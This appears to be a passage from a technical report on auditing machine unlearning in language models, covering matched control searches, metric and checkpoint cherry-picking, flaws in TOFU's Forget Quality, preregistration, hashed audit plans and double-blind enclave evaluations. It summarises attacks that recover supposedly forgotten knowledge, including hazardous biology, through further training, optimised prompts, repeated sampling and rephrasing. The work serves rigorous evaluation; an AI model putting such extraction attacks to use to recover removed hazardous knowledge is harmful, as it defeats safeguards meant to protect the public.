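Singh and colleagues' method, JensUn, trains a model to answer "No idea". The trained model got none of the 100 history questions right under any of their rewordings, whereas the original model got 76% right on the same test. To check the judge, six people reviewed 360 of its verdicts and agreed unanimously on 96.7% of them.

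A score of zero can't come from lucky guesses, and no control could score lower. With 100 independent questions, the upper bound on the true score is about 3%. That bound applies only to prompting. When the researchers trained the model further on related facts it was supposed to keep, 23% of the forgotten answers came back. After they doubled the length of unlearning, the same further training brought the score to only 3%.

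### Running the same search on the control

The most important remedy is a **matched search**, which extends the earlier advice on optimised prompts. The auditor repeats the entire search on the never-trained control, with the same prompt writer, hidden answers, judge, stopping rule and maximum number of prompts, then compares the two models' final success rates on each question. Mandal and Gottwald made an equivalent comparison for further training, using image generators.

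For TOFU, a matched search is practical because the control needs only a short round of training on the other authors. WMDP has no such control, but the auditor could use decoys. For each question, the auditor would give the prompt writer a randomly chosen wrong option as the "hidden answer" and run the search again on the unlearned model. If the search led the model to the wrong options nearly as often as to the right ones, the 93% would mostly measure how persuasive the prompts are. If it rarely succeeded with the wrong options, the model probably retains some of the knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because a wrong option may be less plausible than the right one even to a model without the knowledge.

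Matching doesn't help if the questions are too easy to guess. If the control gets 94% of the questions right within ten tries, even a model that remembers everything can beat it by at most six points. An auditor who wants to allow many tries needs questions whose answers are hard to guess, such as random codes or full names.

### Confirming the winner

The next remedy is to retest the winning attack on data that wasn't used to choose it. If one prompt is supposed to work for many facts, the auditor can search with half of the facts and test the winner on the other half. Because this **held-out confirmation** is a single test, it can use the full 5% level however many prompts the search included. The auditor should publish only the rate from the second half, since pooling the halves would bring back part of the selection bias.

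REBEL writes a separate prompt for each fact, so the auditor can't test a successful prompt on other facts. But the auditor can run the same prompt again. Suppose the first success was a lucky answer with a one-in-1,000 chance. The chance of seeing it again at least once in 20 fresh samples would be only about 2%. A prompt that really elicits the fact should produce it in many of the 20. The auditor should also give each successful prompt to the control, to catch prompts that give the answer away.

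Fresh samples don't help on WMDP because REBEL reads the model's probabilities directly, so the same prompt always gives the same result. The auditor could instead shuffle the order of the options and check whether the model still gives the right one the highest probability.

Tuning the search procedure also requires held-out facts. Rybak and colleagues compared three search schedules on 200 TOFU questions, using a SimNPO model, before settling on a mixture of them. SimNPO is also the method with their highest TOFU score. The effect of this tuning is probably small, since the three schedules scored between 42% and 51%, but an auditor could avoid it by tuning the search on one group of TOFU's fictional authors and measuring its success on another.

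### Reporting every attempt

The auditor should keep and report every attempt, including failures. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often don't explain how they calculated a success rate, and that others can rarely correct the figure afterwards without detailed logs. They had to run new experiments because the existing records weren't enough. A useful log would contain every prompt, seed, answer and score for both the unlearned model and the control.

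The audit report should also show how many tries succeeded for each question. REBEL stops at its first success, so its results can't distinguish a fact that would leak once in 4,000 tries from one that would leak hundreds of times. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers before counting a success. The auditor could continue each search for a fixed number of tries after the first leak, on both models.

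The main result should be a curve that shows success after one try, two, four and so on, with the control and the original model on the same chart. A single number would not show cases like LoUK, which scores far below the control at first but nearly catches up by 128 tries. A curve also lets readers look up the result for the number of tries they consider realistic. An ordinary user might ask a question five times, while someone using a program to send it could ask thousands of times.

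The curve can also show when more tries stop helping the audit. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' TOFU results, the original model beats the control by 12 points with one try, 28 with 32 tries and 26 with 128 tries. With enough tries, both would get nearly everything right, and the auditor could no longer tell a model that knows the facts from one that guesses them.

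## Checking a developer's choice of metrics, seeds and checkpoints

An auditor who searches long enough will find an apparent leak in a clean model, and a developer who searches long enough will find a test that a leaky model passes. Suppose the model in the hypothetical audit leaks exactly the margin on each of the four metrics, so that each metric has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it. If a pass on any one metric is enough and the metrics are independent, the chance of a false clearance is

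1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 18.5%

If the model has to pass all four, the chance stays at or below 5%, by the intersection-union argument.

The four metrics are correlated, so the real figure for "any one" would be below 18.5%. But with four metrics, three seeds and five checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points during unlearning), the developer has 60 results to pick from. If they were independent, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would wrongly clear the model. The developer may also be able to choose the threshold for a leak, the question format, the size of the forget set, how the model picks each word and which attacks to run.

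### A p-value that rewards small tests

TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, comes with a score called **Forget Quality**. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, define it in these steps:

1. For each question about the forgotten authors, write a reworded correct answer and five wrong answers in the same style. If the author writes historical fiction, a wrong answer might say romance.
2. Divide the average probability that the model gives the wrong answers by the probability it gives the correct one, adjusting for length. A model that knows the fact has a low ratio.
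3. Calculate the same ratios for a never-trained control.
4. Compare the two sets of ratios with a **Kolmogorov-Smirnov test**. For every possible cutoff, the test takes the share of each model's ratios that fall below it, and finds the largest gap between the two shares.
5. Report the test's p-value as the Forget Quality.

A high p-value counts as success because the test couldn't tell the unlearned model from the control. This is the mistake of treating a non-significant result as evidence of absence, turned into a headline score. When both models answer the same number of questions, the p-value for all but small gaps is roughly

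2 × e^(−gap² × number of questions)

The same gap therefore gives a much higher Forget Quality on a small forget set. The last two columns of the table are Maini and colleagues' results for a Llama model, and the others follow from the formula.

| Forgotten authors | Questions | Gap needed to fail at 0.05 | Forget Quality if the gap is 0.2 | Model before unlearning | Base model never trained on TOFU |
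|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.0005 | 0.165 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.14 | 0.0007 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.030 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.0000002 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.003 |

A gap of 0.2 passes easily with two authors and fails by a wide margin with 20. Before anything is unlearned, the model's p-value is far lower on the largest set than on the smallest. But working backwards through the formula gives a smaller gap on the largest set, about 0.33 compared with 0.45 on the smallest.

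The base model never saw any of TOFU's authors, so it has nothing to forget. It passes when the forget set has two authors but fails with ten or 20, probably because it never learned the style of TOFU's answers either. A harmless model can therefore fail when the forget set is large, and a leak can go undetected when it is small. A developer who is allowed to choose the size has an obvious reason to choose two authors.

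Even with only two authors to forget, none of the four unlearning methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached the 0.05 needed to pass. Some reached it with ten, but only after unlearning had badly damaged the model. The researchers warn that a model producing gibberish can score well, because it may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers. (A model with random weights, however, scored only 0.0005 with two authors.) They therefore report Forget Quality alongside a measure of the model's remaining abilities.

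Reporting the gap itself, with an upper confidence bound, would be better. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, the unlearning method NPO had a Forget Quality of 0.919 with two authors and 0.942 with 20. Although these scores are similar, the rough 95% upper bound on the gap is 0.43 with two authors and 0.13 with 20.

Differences between high scores also mean little. Maini and colleagues compared never-trained controls with one another and got p-values from 0.77 to 0.99. If a developer advertises a score of 0.999 against a competitor's 0.919, the difference is probably noise.

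### The developers' metric and a common one

Gupta and colleagues also compared six unlearning methods using the same starting model and metrics. One of them, SPUL, doesn't change the model's weights. It puts a learned sequence of vectors in front of each prompt to steer the model away from the forgotten material. SPUL's developers measure forget accuracy, a score based on individual tokens.

| Forgotten authors | SPUL's forget accuracy | SPUL's Forget Quality | Approximate gap |
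|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.1% | 0.266 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 60.2% | 0.006 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 59.5% | 0.001 | 0.14 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the developers' metric hides a collapse as the forget set grows. Forget Quality falls similarly, from 0.405 to 0.006, for a second method, ICUL, which puts examples with wrong answers in the prompt.

The last column, again calculated by working backwards through the formula, suggests that SPUL's gap shrank rather than grew, though the estimate from 40 questions is very noisy. Forget Quality fell because the test had ten times as many questions, and forget accuracy, which stayed steady, was the better guide on this point.

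Comparing methods on the same forget set is fairer. With 20 authors, NPO's gap was about 0.04, far below SPUL's 0.14. SPUL also scored about 0.23 for remaining abilities, against roughly 0.5 for NPO. SPUL's forget accuracy isn't much evidence of selective forgetting, since its accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep was also about 61%. An auditor who saw only the developers' metric would have missed the comparison with NPO, and one who saw only Forget Quality would have blamed the size of the forget set.

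### Other choices that change the result

The choice of reference answer can change an unlearning score. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried to make a Llama model unlearn two TOFU authors. Its Forget Quality, on a logarithmic scale where zero is perfect, improved from −20.73 to −5.03, which is still a failing score but looks like progress. But the model repeated some of the answers it was supposed to forget word for word, including the hard-to-guess jobs of the parents of one author, Al-Kuwaiti. When the researchers calculated the score with the original answers instead of the reworded ones, it dropped to −31.05.

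An unlearning method's results can depend on the question format. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 methods on hazardous biology, measuring both multiple-choice accuracy and whether the model's written answers agreed with the original model's. Some models with equal multiple-choice scores differed greatly in what they wrote. Methods that train a model to refuse did badly on multiple choice, but their written results varied much more. This is probably because a model can reply "I don't know" while still giving the right option the highest probability.

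Test format also affects the evidence that a model has kept its other abilities. Models unlearned with NPO did about as well as those unlearned with RMU on general multiple-choice tests, but much worse when they had to follow instructions or write out solutions to maths problems. A developer who reported only multiple-choice results would hide that damage. Thaker and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that small, harmless changes to benchmark questions could reverse the apparent result.

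Gupta and colleagues set their judge's cutoff for flagging a leak at 0.2. A person checked ten of the answers and found six leaks. On those ten, a cutoff of 0.18 would flag nine and a cutoff of 0.25 only five. The researchers picked the ten to cover a range of scores, so the full results may be less sensitive to the cutoff, but finding out would require trying other cutoffs on them.

**The list of attacks.** The same researchers asked the forget-set questions plainly in seven other languages and found leaks in only 3% of answers, compared with more than 70% under their English attacks. However, they used a different measure, word overlap, for the translated questions. If the reference answers were in English, word overlap could easily miss a correct answer in Arabic or Japanese, two of the three languages with no measured leaks. A developer could truthfully report only the 3% and mislead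 readers about how much the model still leaks.

Reisizadeh and colleagues found that checking a single answer per question can miss leaks that appear over many random samples, so the developer should report the decoding setting and the number of answers generated per question.

An average over randomly chosen facts can hide severe leaks of a few. If 5% of the people in a forget set have a 60% chance of exposure and everyone else has none, the average is 3%, which is below a five-percentage-point margin.

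In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that random samples understate leakage. They mixed strongly memorised items into the forget set, then tested whether an attacker could tell those items, once unlearned, from ones the model had never seen. For one method, the attacker identified at least 20% of the memorised images while wrongly flagging only 1% of the unseen ones. For short text sequences, the figure reached 54%.

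Well-tuned methods also protected memorised items better when the forget set contained nothing else. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that ordinary items dilute the training signal when a method unlearns both kinds together. A developer who tests unlearning on a forget set of only memorised items could therefore still get a flattering result. The auditor should use the mixture that real deletion requests would produce and report results for the memorised items separately. The auditor must choose those items without using the audited model's answers, to avoid introducing another selection problem.

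### Tests of the metrics themselves

Some metrics are better than others. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 metrics on 30 small Llama models trained on facts about 20 TOFU authors and another 30 trained on similar material without those facts. Their first score for each metric is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen model with the facts higher than one without them.

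They also ran two stress tests on unlearned models. In the first, they retrained the models on the forgotten facts. A metric scores 1 if the models that counted as clean by that metric relearn the facts no faster than a control learns them. In the second, they compressed the models to four bits per weight. A metric scores 1 if compression doesn't bring the knowledge back.

| Metric | Ranks models correctly | Further training | Compression |
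|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

Extraction Strength, which had the best combined score, measures how little of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. Truth Ratio, the basis of Forget Quality, ranked models best but did poorly once the models were trained further. The ranking test compares models trained on the facts with models that were not, so a metric can do well on it and still fail to detect knowledge that unlearning has only hidden.

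These rankings may not carry over to other kinds of model. *Open-MMUnlearning* ran similar tests on 13 metrics for models that also handle images. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, had the best combined score. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was best at detecting knowledge but did less well under the stress tests.

How a benchmark combines metrics can also change its ranking of methods. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight unlearning methods by forgetting, privacy and remaining abilities. The privacy score measured how closely a model resembled the control when an attacker tried to work out which texts had been in its training data. SimNPO came first and GradDiff last when all three scores were included, but leaving out privacy moved GradDiff to first and SimNPO to sixth.

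GradDiff scored 0.97 for forgetting, while the never-trained control scored only 0.31. It led because it suppressed the answers far below the level of a model that had never learned them. With privacy included, it came last because Dorna and colleagues used a harmonic mean, which is close to zero whenever any one score is. An ordinary average of the same three scores would have put GradDiff second. A developer promoting GradDiff could therefore get it a good ranking by changing the kind of average, without leaving out any metric.

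### Picking a seed or a checkpoint

Unlearning doesn't always improve steadily. Maini and colleagues tested their models after each pass through the forget set. With two of the four methods, Forget Quality first rose while the model's other abilities fell sharply, then the abilities gradually recovered while Forget Quality declined. If a developer quoted Forget Quality from an early checkpoint and the other abilities from a late one, no single checkpoint would have both results.

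Choosing the checkpoint with the highest Forget Quality also favours checkpoints that scored well by luck. Suppose a leaky model has a 20% chance of passing at each of five checkpoints. If the results were independent, at least one checkpoint would pass 67% of the time. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the real figure would be lower, but the chosen checkpoint's score would still be too high on average.

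Tuning gives a developer more models to choose from. Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 tuning trials, and they warn that the rule for choosing the best trial can change how the methods rank. If each of 27 leaky models independently had a 5% chance of being wrongly cleared, there would be a 75% chance that at least one passed.

It is reasonable for a developer to train several models and release the best, which may well result in a better release. But it is a mistake to report the winning score as though it came from a single test. In Khan and Sohel's experiment, for example, only one of three seeds met the 5% limit, and by less than a percentage point. If each score came from 400 independent questions, the standard error would be about 1.1 points, so all three models could easily be equally leaky. The developer could release the one that passed, but should test it again on fresh questions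 before claiming that it meets the limit.

### Selective reporting and honest disagreement

These experiments show that results depend on choices, but not that anyone made those choices to mislead. Fan and colleagues surveyed 12 methods and found that earlier work had measured forgetting in both question formats for only three. That may just be habit, since different benchmarks use different formats. Dorna and colleagues left privacy scores out of their tuning because the scores require a never-trained control, which a developer usually doesn't have.

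Researchers also disagree about what unlearning should achieve. Cho and colleagues think an unlearned model should give the same distribution of answers as a control model that never saw the facts. Their metric, FADE, samples answers from both models and measures how improbable each model's answers are under the other. When Cho and colleagues asked control models for the profession of an invented author's father, the most likely answers included dermatologist and photographer. Unlearned models tended to refuse, write gibberish or repeat a single word. One answered "the the the the", although its unlearning method had a nearly perfect Forget Quality score on that forget set.

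None of the five methods tested on TOFU came close to matching the small distance between two controls. Whether that is a failure depends on the client. A person may only want the model not to reveal their phone number, and a model that answers "the the the the" doesn't reveal it. But an outsider could infer from the strange reply that someone had asked for the deletion, and a privacy regulator might reasonably object to that. For hazardous biology, a refusal would be acceptable if attacks couldn't get past it.

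An auditor can usually tell the two cases apart by asking for a reason that doesn't depend on the results. "The client needs to know what users can make the model write" is a good reason for using written answers. It would be less convincing from a developer who had used multiple-choice questions until the latest model failed them. The auditor doesn't have to prove bad faith, because either case requires the same checks.

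### What to check

The auditor should first ask for every run, including failed ones, with its seed, settings, checkpoints and scores. Training logs and computing bills can help the auditor check whether the list is complete. The developer should also hand over the model's saved answers, so that the auditor can calculate metrics the developer left out. Dorna and colleagues set a good example by releasing more than 450 models and publishing the separate scores behind their rankings.

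The main test should use the exact model the developer will release, with the same compression and system prompt. A cryptographic hash of the model file can confirm that nobody swapped it after the test. The questions should be new to the developer, so that the test also checks the chosen model on held-out data.

The auditor should then vary the choices that have no obviously right value, such as the judge's cutoff, the decoding setting and the wording of the questions. If the model passes with a cutoff of 0.3 but fails at 0.2, for example, the report should give both results, and someone should read the answers that scored between the two. These extra results show how easily the verdict changes, and they shouldn't give the developer another way to pass.

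To support a claim that a model lacks the knowledge, the model should have to pass every primary metric on a list agreed before anyone sees the results. Each added metric gives a model that does lack the knowledge another chance to fail, so the auditor should keep the list short and leave out metrics that can't reliably distinguish models with the knowledge from models without it.

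## Fixing the audit plan before the results are known

Most of the corrections so far depend on choices that someone must make before seeing any results, such as the margin, the family of tests, the primary metric and the order of the attacks. **Preregistration** lets outsiders check that these choices were made before the results. The auditor records the hypotheses, tests and decision rules, with a verifiable date, before anyone knows how the model scored.

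Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much freedom a researcher has without such a record. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift towards an irrelevant number. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong shift away from the number. A researcher could have picked three models that happened to agree and presented them as a robustness check. Trying another combination takes seconds and costs pennies, so people can search for a result without noticing. An auditor who attacks a model with prompts has the same freedom.

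### A plan for the hypothetical audit

The plan below binds both the auditor and the developer. As in earlier examples, its cutoffs assume that the never-trained control scores exactly 25% and that the questions are independent.

| Item | What the parties register |
|---|---|
| Claim and margin | Recovery means that at least one attack beats the control. Absence means that no listed attack beats it by ten points or more. Biosecurity specialists set the margin. |
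| Model version | The exact file the developer will release, with its compression and system prompt |
| Control | A model trained without the forget set, which gets the same attacks and budgets |
| Primary metric | Whether the right option's letter gets the highest probability, averaged over three seeds. The other three metrics are exploratory. |
| Attacks and budgets | Eight attacks, two of each kind, each with a fixed number of prompts, samples or training steps |
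| Family and correction | Eight tests. Holm's procedure at 4% for recovery, with another 1% reserved for new attacks. Each absence test at 5%. |
| Stopping rule | Every attack runs on all 200 questions, whatever the earlier attacks find |
| Held-out facts | 200 main questions and 200 reserve questions, all new to the developer |
| Failed runs | A run that crashes before producing scores restarts with the same seed, at most twice. If an attack never finishes, the audit can't show absence. |
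| Decision rule | Recovery if any attack gets 67 or more correct answers. Absence if all eight get 58 or fewer. Otherwise inconclusive. |
| Publication | The auditor publishes every result within 60 days. The developer can correct factual errors but can't block the report. |

Reserving 1% for new attacks lowers the first threshold for each listed attack from 0.625% to 0.5%, but the cutoff here stays at 67 correct answers, which has a p-value of about 0.44%.

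A real plan would register formulas as well as cutoffs, because nobody knows the control's score in advance. The formulas would account for noise in that score and for differences between further-training runs.

The parties should also check the plan's power before they sign it. If the eight absence tests are independent, a perfect removal has only about an even chance of passing all of them with 200 questions, but about a 97% chance with 400. Adding questions after a disappointing result would give the developer a second chance to pass. The example keeps 200 questions to stay comparable with earlier examples, but a developer facing this audit should ask for 400.

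The rule for failed runs should also cover individual answers. In Vaccaro's template for preregistering experiments, researchers state beforehand how they will treat refused or malformed responses. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 200 questions on the written-answer metric and gets 35 of the rest right. Its score is 17.5% if refusals count as wrong and 35% if the auditor drops them.

The template also has fields for the exact model version and, for a model used over the internet, the date of access, because a provider can change such a model without changing its name.

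### Three verdicts

Here are three possible outcomes of the audit, with each attack's number of correct answers averaged over the three seeds and rounded.

| Attack | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training A | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| Further training B | 64 | 52 | 55 |
| Optimised prompt A | 61 | 49 | 58 |
| Optimised prompt B | 55 | 54 | 51 |
| Repeated sampling A | 58 | 47 | 53 |
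| Repeated sampling B | 52 | 51 | 49 |
| Rephrasing A | 60 | 55 | 56 |
| Rephrasing B | 49 | 46 | 50 |
| **Verdict** | Recovery shown | Absence shown within the listed attacks | Inconclusive |

Further training A passes the cutoff of 67, which is enough to show recovery because the plan requires only one successful attack. The developer agreed to this rule, so it can't dismiss the result on the grounds that the other seven attacks failed. The auditor can't count the 64 and the 61 as further leaks, although both would have passed an uncorrected test. The successful attack scored 37%, but the corrected lower bound is about 28%. The report should therefore claim a recovery of at least three points and leave any estimate of its size to a run on fresh questions, since the best of eight scores is probably too high.

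The highest score is 57, so the verdict is "absence shown within the listed attacks." The auditor can say that none of these eight attacks, at these budgets, raises this version of the model's score ten points above the control, but not that the knowledge is gone. The verdict also lapses if the developer trains the model further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends that every audit finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when they change.

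The audit is **inconclusive** because one attack got 62 correct answers, which is too many to show absence and too few to show recovery. Without a fixed rule, the auditor could argue that 62 is significant on its own, and the developer could point to the seven attacks that the model passed. Under the plan, the report states that the audit didn't settle the question, and the parties can then register a larger audit with new test questions.

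That second audit also gives a leaky model a second chance to pass by luck. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a protocol for AI systems that do research. When such a system reports a result, the protocol tests whether similar systems could have reached it without the original system's experiments. Every audit uses up part of an error budget fixed in advance, even if the audit is never finished. Otherwise a claimant could abandon any audit that was going badly and start again.

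Halving the error rate with each repeated audit, as suggested earlier, is a budget of this kind. Giving the first audit an error rate of 2.5% would lower the cutoff for absence from 58 to 56, and would lower the chance that a perfect removal passes each test from 92% to about 86%.

Ning and colleagues reported one comparison as incomplete because only 59 of its 60 planned pairs of runs gave usable results. In their two main examples, none of 96 attempts reproduced the result, which puts a 99% upper bound of 4.7% on the success rate. But if a method works 1% of the time, an audit with 96 attempts would still miss it 38% of the time. They also ran these audits themselves, and their protocol requires an independent authority to countersign an audit before it counts as a formal certificate.

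### What existing proposals ask for

No public standard covers preregistration for unlearning audits, but several general proposals come close. The most complete is *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues. They note that developers have a strong incentive to report only flattering benchmarks, and that the largest companies disclose little in their reports about why they chose the published tests or whether they ran others. Their protocol has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and review. Evaluators submit the plan to a time-stamped repository at the end of the third phase and explain any departures from it in the final report.

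*PREP-Eval v1.0* puts pilot tests after registration and lets evaluators adjust the analysis after a first look at the data. This is too loose for an audit that can fail a model, though it is reasonable for a company testing whether its customer-service bot works. In an unlearning audit, the pilots should come before registration and use separate practice questions, and any analysis the auditor changes after seeing the data should count as exploratory.

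Vaccaro's template is stricter about the pilots and requires researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried during development. Testing fifteen prompts before registering one may not be wrong, but readers need to know that it happened.

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes its practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. According to a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors pledge money to projects, the draft compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. Brundage and colleagues, according to the same proposal, recommend registering evaluation protocols before the results are known.

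Nine countries and the European Union built on NIST's draft when they wrote guidance for outside evaluators. That guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, recommends that evaluators define in advance what they are measuring and document each change to the test, the reason for it and its effect on the results. But it doesn't cover red-team testing, in which testers try to break a system's safeguards, and which makes up most of an unlearning audit.

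Researchers can also develop their prompts and analysis on current models, register them with a list of eligible future models, and test the first one released. They can't tune the prompts to that model because it doesn't exist yet when they register them. This would suit a regulator that checks each new release from the same developer, but it suits a single audit less well because attacks developed on last year's model may be too weak for this year's.

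Few evaluators have adopted any of this. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected public information on 635 AI benchmarks and found a link to a preregistration for 0.0% of them. Their system gathers most of its data automatically from sources that may have nowhere to put such a link, so the true figure could be a little higher. The Manifund proposal's author read 29 published case studies from a Singaporean programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. Only three let a reader work out the decision rule, and only one gave an explicit number. (The author is raising money for a preregistration tool, and so has an interest in finding a gap.)

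Some researchers register their studies of AI. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, has a public preregistration and a list of departures from it. According to its methods section, the preregistration was timestamped before the paper was posted, but that doesn't by itself prove that the plan came before the results. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) is better documented. Its plan is timestamped, a log records the time of every later change, and the registration discloses that three of the training runs took place before the plan was final.

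### Hiding the attack list from the developer

If the auditor publishes the plan, the developer can train the model to resist exactly the eight attacks it lists. The model may then pass every test and still leak to a similar ninth attack. But if the auditor keeps the plan secret, nobody else can check that it existed before the results.

A **cryptographic hash** solves most of this. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the contents. The auditor can therefore publish the string now and the file later:

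1. The parties publish the open part of the plan, with the margin, the metric, the number and kinds of attacks, the cutoffs and the decision rule.
2. The auditor puts the exact prompts, code, seeds and questions into a sealed file and publishes its hash, with a timestamp from an independent service.
3. The developer publishes the hash of the model file.
4. The auditor runs the attacks.
5. The auditor opens the sealed file, and anyone who receives it can check that it matches the published hash.

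For hazardous biology, only the regulator should receive the opened file. To help protect the developer from unfair attacks that it can't see, such as prompts that contain the answers, a referee whom both sides accept should read the file before the auditor seals it.

The developer still learns that the audit will include further training and optimised prompts. This does no harm, because making the model more resistant to further training in general improves the removal.

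To seal a short secret, such as a random seed between one and a million, the auditor adds a long random string, called a salt, before hashing it. Otherwise the developer can hash all million possibilities almost instantly and see which one matches. *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that plan long experiments, sealed its seeds with a salt. Its software also blocked the main run unless all 167 locked files matched their hashes. An auditor should lock the plan first, but *SlowLab*'s lock left out the preregistration documents, whose hashes the researchers recorded only afterwards.

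The tool in the Manifund proposal hashes a short file that sets out the test and its threshold, gets an independent timestamp, and later reports whether the result passed or failed, or whether the file was altered. According to the proposal, a matching hash proves only that the threshold was set before the result, not that the result is correct. The tool also can't yet link the file to evidence from the run.

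An auditor could seal ten plans with different margins and open whichever one gave the desired verdict. To prevent this, a public registry should give each audit a number and accept only one plan for each number.

Alternatively, the auditor can select attacks at random, which requires less secrecy. The auditor publishes 40 attacks, waits for the developer to hand over the final model, and then draws eight by public lottery. The developer has to prepare for all 40. If ten of them work, the chance that the draw misses all ten is about 8%.

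### Keeping the questions secret during the test

Sealing the questions protects them until the audit starts. But if the auditor sends them to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record them. If the developer instead gives the auditor a copy of the model, it risks losing a valuable secret.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind tried a way around this, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe. The model ran inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can prove which code it is running and keeps its contents hidden from the parties outside. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the test prompts. ("Double-blind" has a different meaning in medicine, where neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the real drug.)

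The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software. The auditing organisation AVERI tested the model with unreleased prompts from the benchmark developer MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts. The AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI security institute had tried the software in 2024, but only with the old public model GPT-2 and public questions, so neither side had anything to keep secret.

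*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a procedure in which the developer supplies the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator supplies the questions and the scoring code. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. If their programs have to work closely together, each side can first upload a mock version for the other to test with. Both then upload the real files, with parts of the code blacked out if necessary, and review and approve the code.

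An unlearning audit would need some changes from the pilot. The attack code is one of the secrets, so the developer can't review it and the referee should instead. The pilot only sent prompts, but attacks that train the model further have to change a copy of its weights inside the enclave. The never-trained control needs the same treatment as the audited model.

Google also couldn't see the model's responses. In an unlearning audit, a developer in that position couldn't point out that the judge had mistaken an invented answer for a leak. The referee would have to read a sample of the answers on the developer's behalf.

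A developer that has deleted 10,000 phone numbers knows what the auditor will ask about, so the auditor can keep only the wording of the questions secret. Secrecy helps more when the forget set is a whole subject, such as dangerous virology, because the auditor can ask about facts that the developer's unlearning data didn't include.

Governments are also starting to use hidden test data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that keeps the data away from models until the test. The programme starts with models that handle both images and text.

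### Leaving room for new attacks

An obvious objection to registering the audit plan is that attackers don't register theirs. People often think of the best attack on a model only after reading its answers for an hour, and an auditor limited to the eight attacks on the list would never try it.

But preregistration limits only what counts towards the verdict. The auditor can try anything on practice questions, as often as they like. They can't use the same data both to find an attack and to prove that it works, a rule that the Center for Open Science's *Future-proof your research. Preregister your next study* gives for research in general. That is why the example plan sets aside 200 reserve questions and 1% of the error rate.

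Suppose the auditor spends two weeks inventing attacks. Before opening the reserve questions, they name up to five finalists and fix their code. With five, each finalist gets a fifth of the 1%, so it needs 69 correct answers out of 200 to show recovery. An attack that truly lifts the model's accuracy to 40% would reach that threshold about 95% of the time, and one that lifts it to 35% would reach it about 59% of the time. Naming fewer finalists lowers the threshold, and a single finalist needs only 66 correct answers.

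The chance of a false recovery finding over the whole audit stays within 5%, with up to 4% from the listed attacks and up to 1% from the new ones. The auditor should also add the finalists to the list for the absence claim, which then holds only if the model gives 58 or fewer correct answers under each of them too. This needs no correction, as with the original eight. An auditor who wants still more freedom, including to stop early, can register a plan based on e-values.

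Some discoveries don't fit this procedure. A tester may get a private phone number from the model in a long conversation that nobody can turn into a repeatable attack. If the number is correct and wasn't in the prompts, the auditor hardly needs a p-value, because the chance of guessing a full phone number is tiny. The plan should count such a case as recovery if the referee confirms it and the control doesn't produce the number under the same prompts.

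### Does preregistration work?

Medicine and psychology have much more experience with fixing plans in advance. Most countries require drug companies to register their methods and analysis plans before a clinical trial, and the main US registry has more than half a million entries. Carro and colleagues trace such rules to a culture in which companies often hid evidence that a drug didn't work or had side effects.

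Psychology adopted preregistration later, after a replication crisis. Vaccaro describes a large 2015 project that repeated a set of published studies. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the originals but only 36% of the repeats, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large. Since then, preregistered studies have tended to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies.

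We would expect that pattern if registration reduces selective reporting, but it isn't proof. Researchers choose whether to register, and those who do may be more careful anyway, or may study questions with less predictable answers. A more direct test would compare registered plans with the published papers and count the outcomes that changed or disappeared. The pattern in psychology is still a good reason to expect some benefit, and registering an audit takes little work compared with running it.

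Researchers also disagree about the reason for preregistering. Lakens argues that preregistration helps others judge how severely a study tested its claim, meaning how likely the test was to expose the claim if it was false. Rubin (2025) replies that it doesn't always help. A plan that allows changes along the way looks like one such case. If an auditor may replace an attack "for good reason" after seeing some results, nobody can calculate the audit's error rate, however early the plan was registered. When an auditor has to change something, the report should also give the verdict under the original rule.

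### Problems that remain

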